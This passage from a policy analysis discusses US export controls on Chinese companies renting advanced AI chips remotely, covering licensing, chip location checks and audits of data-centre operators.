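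The gap for data centres in the United States is harder to defend. The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative, estimates that they provide about 13% of China's remote access, Rogelberg reports. ByteDance probably accounts for most of that. The centre expects it to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips there by the end of 2026, with a range from 10,000 to 200,000. At a B200's TPP, even 10,000 chips would total about 30 times the overseas threshold. Some of the chips may be unrelated to Chinese AI laboratories, since ByteDance also owns 19.9% of TikTok's American business.

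The US government could close the gap by reviving the 2024 proposal to make American providers identify such customers, or by passing the Remote Access Security Act.

The threat of losing future supplies would probably deter a foreign provider with American chips more effectively than a fine. A cloud company that hopes to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips has a strong reason to keep good records. BIS has also threatened governments, saying that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, stricter chip licensing or a lower standing in the export control system. These threats could persuade Malaysia to cooperate, or they could push it towards Chinese suppliers.

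A provider with Chinese chips has much less to lose. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could itself violate US export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. That gives Washington a legal argument, but a company that buys nothing from the United States can ignore it more easily. BIS also cannot expect Huawei to build a location check into its chips. The practical limit for now is supply, since Chinese chips are weaker than Nvidia's and Chinese companies want them at home.

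### Should Chinese companies be allowed to rent at all?

The first argument for allowing rentals is the revenue they bring. Rogelberg reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis forecasts Chinese investment in the use of American data centres will reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. That seems high given the estimate of 60,000 chips. At an assumed $4 per chip per hour, renting that many for a year would cost about $2 billion, and even 200,000 would cost only $7 billion. The forecast may be higher because it includes long contracts or construction. While chips are scarce, though, providers could probably rent much of the same capacity to other customers.

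Supporters of rentals can also argue that the United States learns more about a customer who rents chips than about a smuggler, and can cut the customer off. According to Rogelberg, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres in third countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily inside its own borders. This suggests that the United States can learn more about customers who rent there, but also that those with the most to hide will rent elsewhere.

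Opponents of remote rental can cite Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. For training a commercial model, he is nearly right. If the chips are too dangerous to sell to a company in Shenzhen, it makes little sense to let the same company use thousands of them in Johor. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, made this case when he welcomed the November rule, saying in Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's best AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Cutting off a customer's access also comes too late if the customer has already downloaded the trained model.

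A complete ban on remote access would make smuggled and Chinese chips more attractive to companies that can now rent chips. Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the Center for Technology and Statecraft's estimate, already expects smuggling networks to shift to Japan, Taiwan and Europe as the new licence requirement makes Southeast Asia harder to use.

The arguments about visibility and cutting off tenants are weaker if nobody has a duty to report. Before November 2026, a Malaysian provider could generally rent thousands of chips to a Chinese company without telling BIS. Case-by-case licensing could fill this gap if BIS names the customer on the licence, limits the number of chips, requires audits and sets an end date. BIS could then refuse the largest training clusters while allowing a Chinese retailer's website. But BIS already has licensing backlogs and may not be able to review such applications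 properly.

### What a location check still contributes

A geofence cannot enforce these rules by itself because the chip cannot identify its user. It receives instructions from the server's main processor, and those instructions are identical whether they come from a user in Shenzhen or Kuala Lumpur. An issuer could write a customer's name into an operating licence, but the chip could not check it, so the issuer would have to rely on the operator to supply the correct name.

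A customer's network address is not much better. A VPN can disguise it, and a whole office may share one. Even an accurate address often doesn't show whether a customer is restricted, because the November rule depends on where a company is headquartered. Screening by address would miss an Alibaba engineer in Singapore, who works for a restricted customer, and wrongly flag an American company's engineer in Shanghai. Addresses are still worth recording. If a small Singapore design studio rents 2,000 chips and all its logins come from Shenzhen, the provider has good reason to look into who owns the studio.

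Location checks can help by tying each chip to a known data centre, whose operator can then answer for the customers. For the Johor data centre, the two kinds of control could fit together like this:

1. BIS licenses 10,000 chips for the site, on condition that the operator identifies large customers and accepts audits.
2. Regular pings confirm that the chips are near Johor, and occasional visits confirm that they are in the right building.
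3. An auditor compares the chip-hours those 10,000 chips could supply with the customers' bills.
4. If many hours are missing or a customer proves to be a shell company, BIS knows which operator to question and can refuse it more chips.

The third step depends on the second. If nobody checked where the chips were, the operator could explain the missing million hours by claiming that 1,400 chips had moved to another site. It could also actually move them to a less careful operator, and the people enforcing the rules about customers would lose track of them.

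BIS already had a legal model in its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), which created a programme for approving particular data centres abroad in advance so that they could receive advanced chips more quickly. Vetting a site and its operator once is much easier than vetting every shipment, and regular pings would give BIS evidence between inspections that the chips were still there.

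With a geofence, the issuer could also stop renewing the chips' operating licences if the provider broke the rules. This would be a powerful threat against a foreign provider that did not fear American courts, but carrying it out would cut off every customer using those chips, perhaps including a Malaysian hospital. The issuer could try to disable only the Chinese customer's racks, but it would have to trust the provider to identify them, and the provider could move the customer to other racks the same day. Ordering the provider to close the account is more precise, so disabling the chips makes sense only if the provider refuses.
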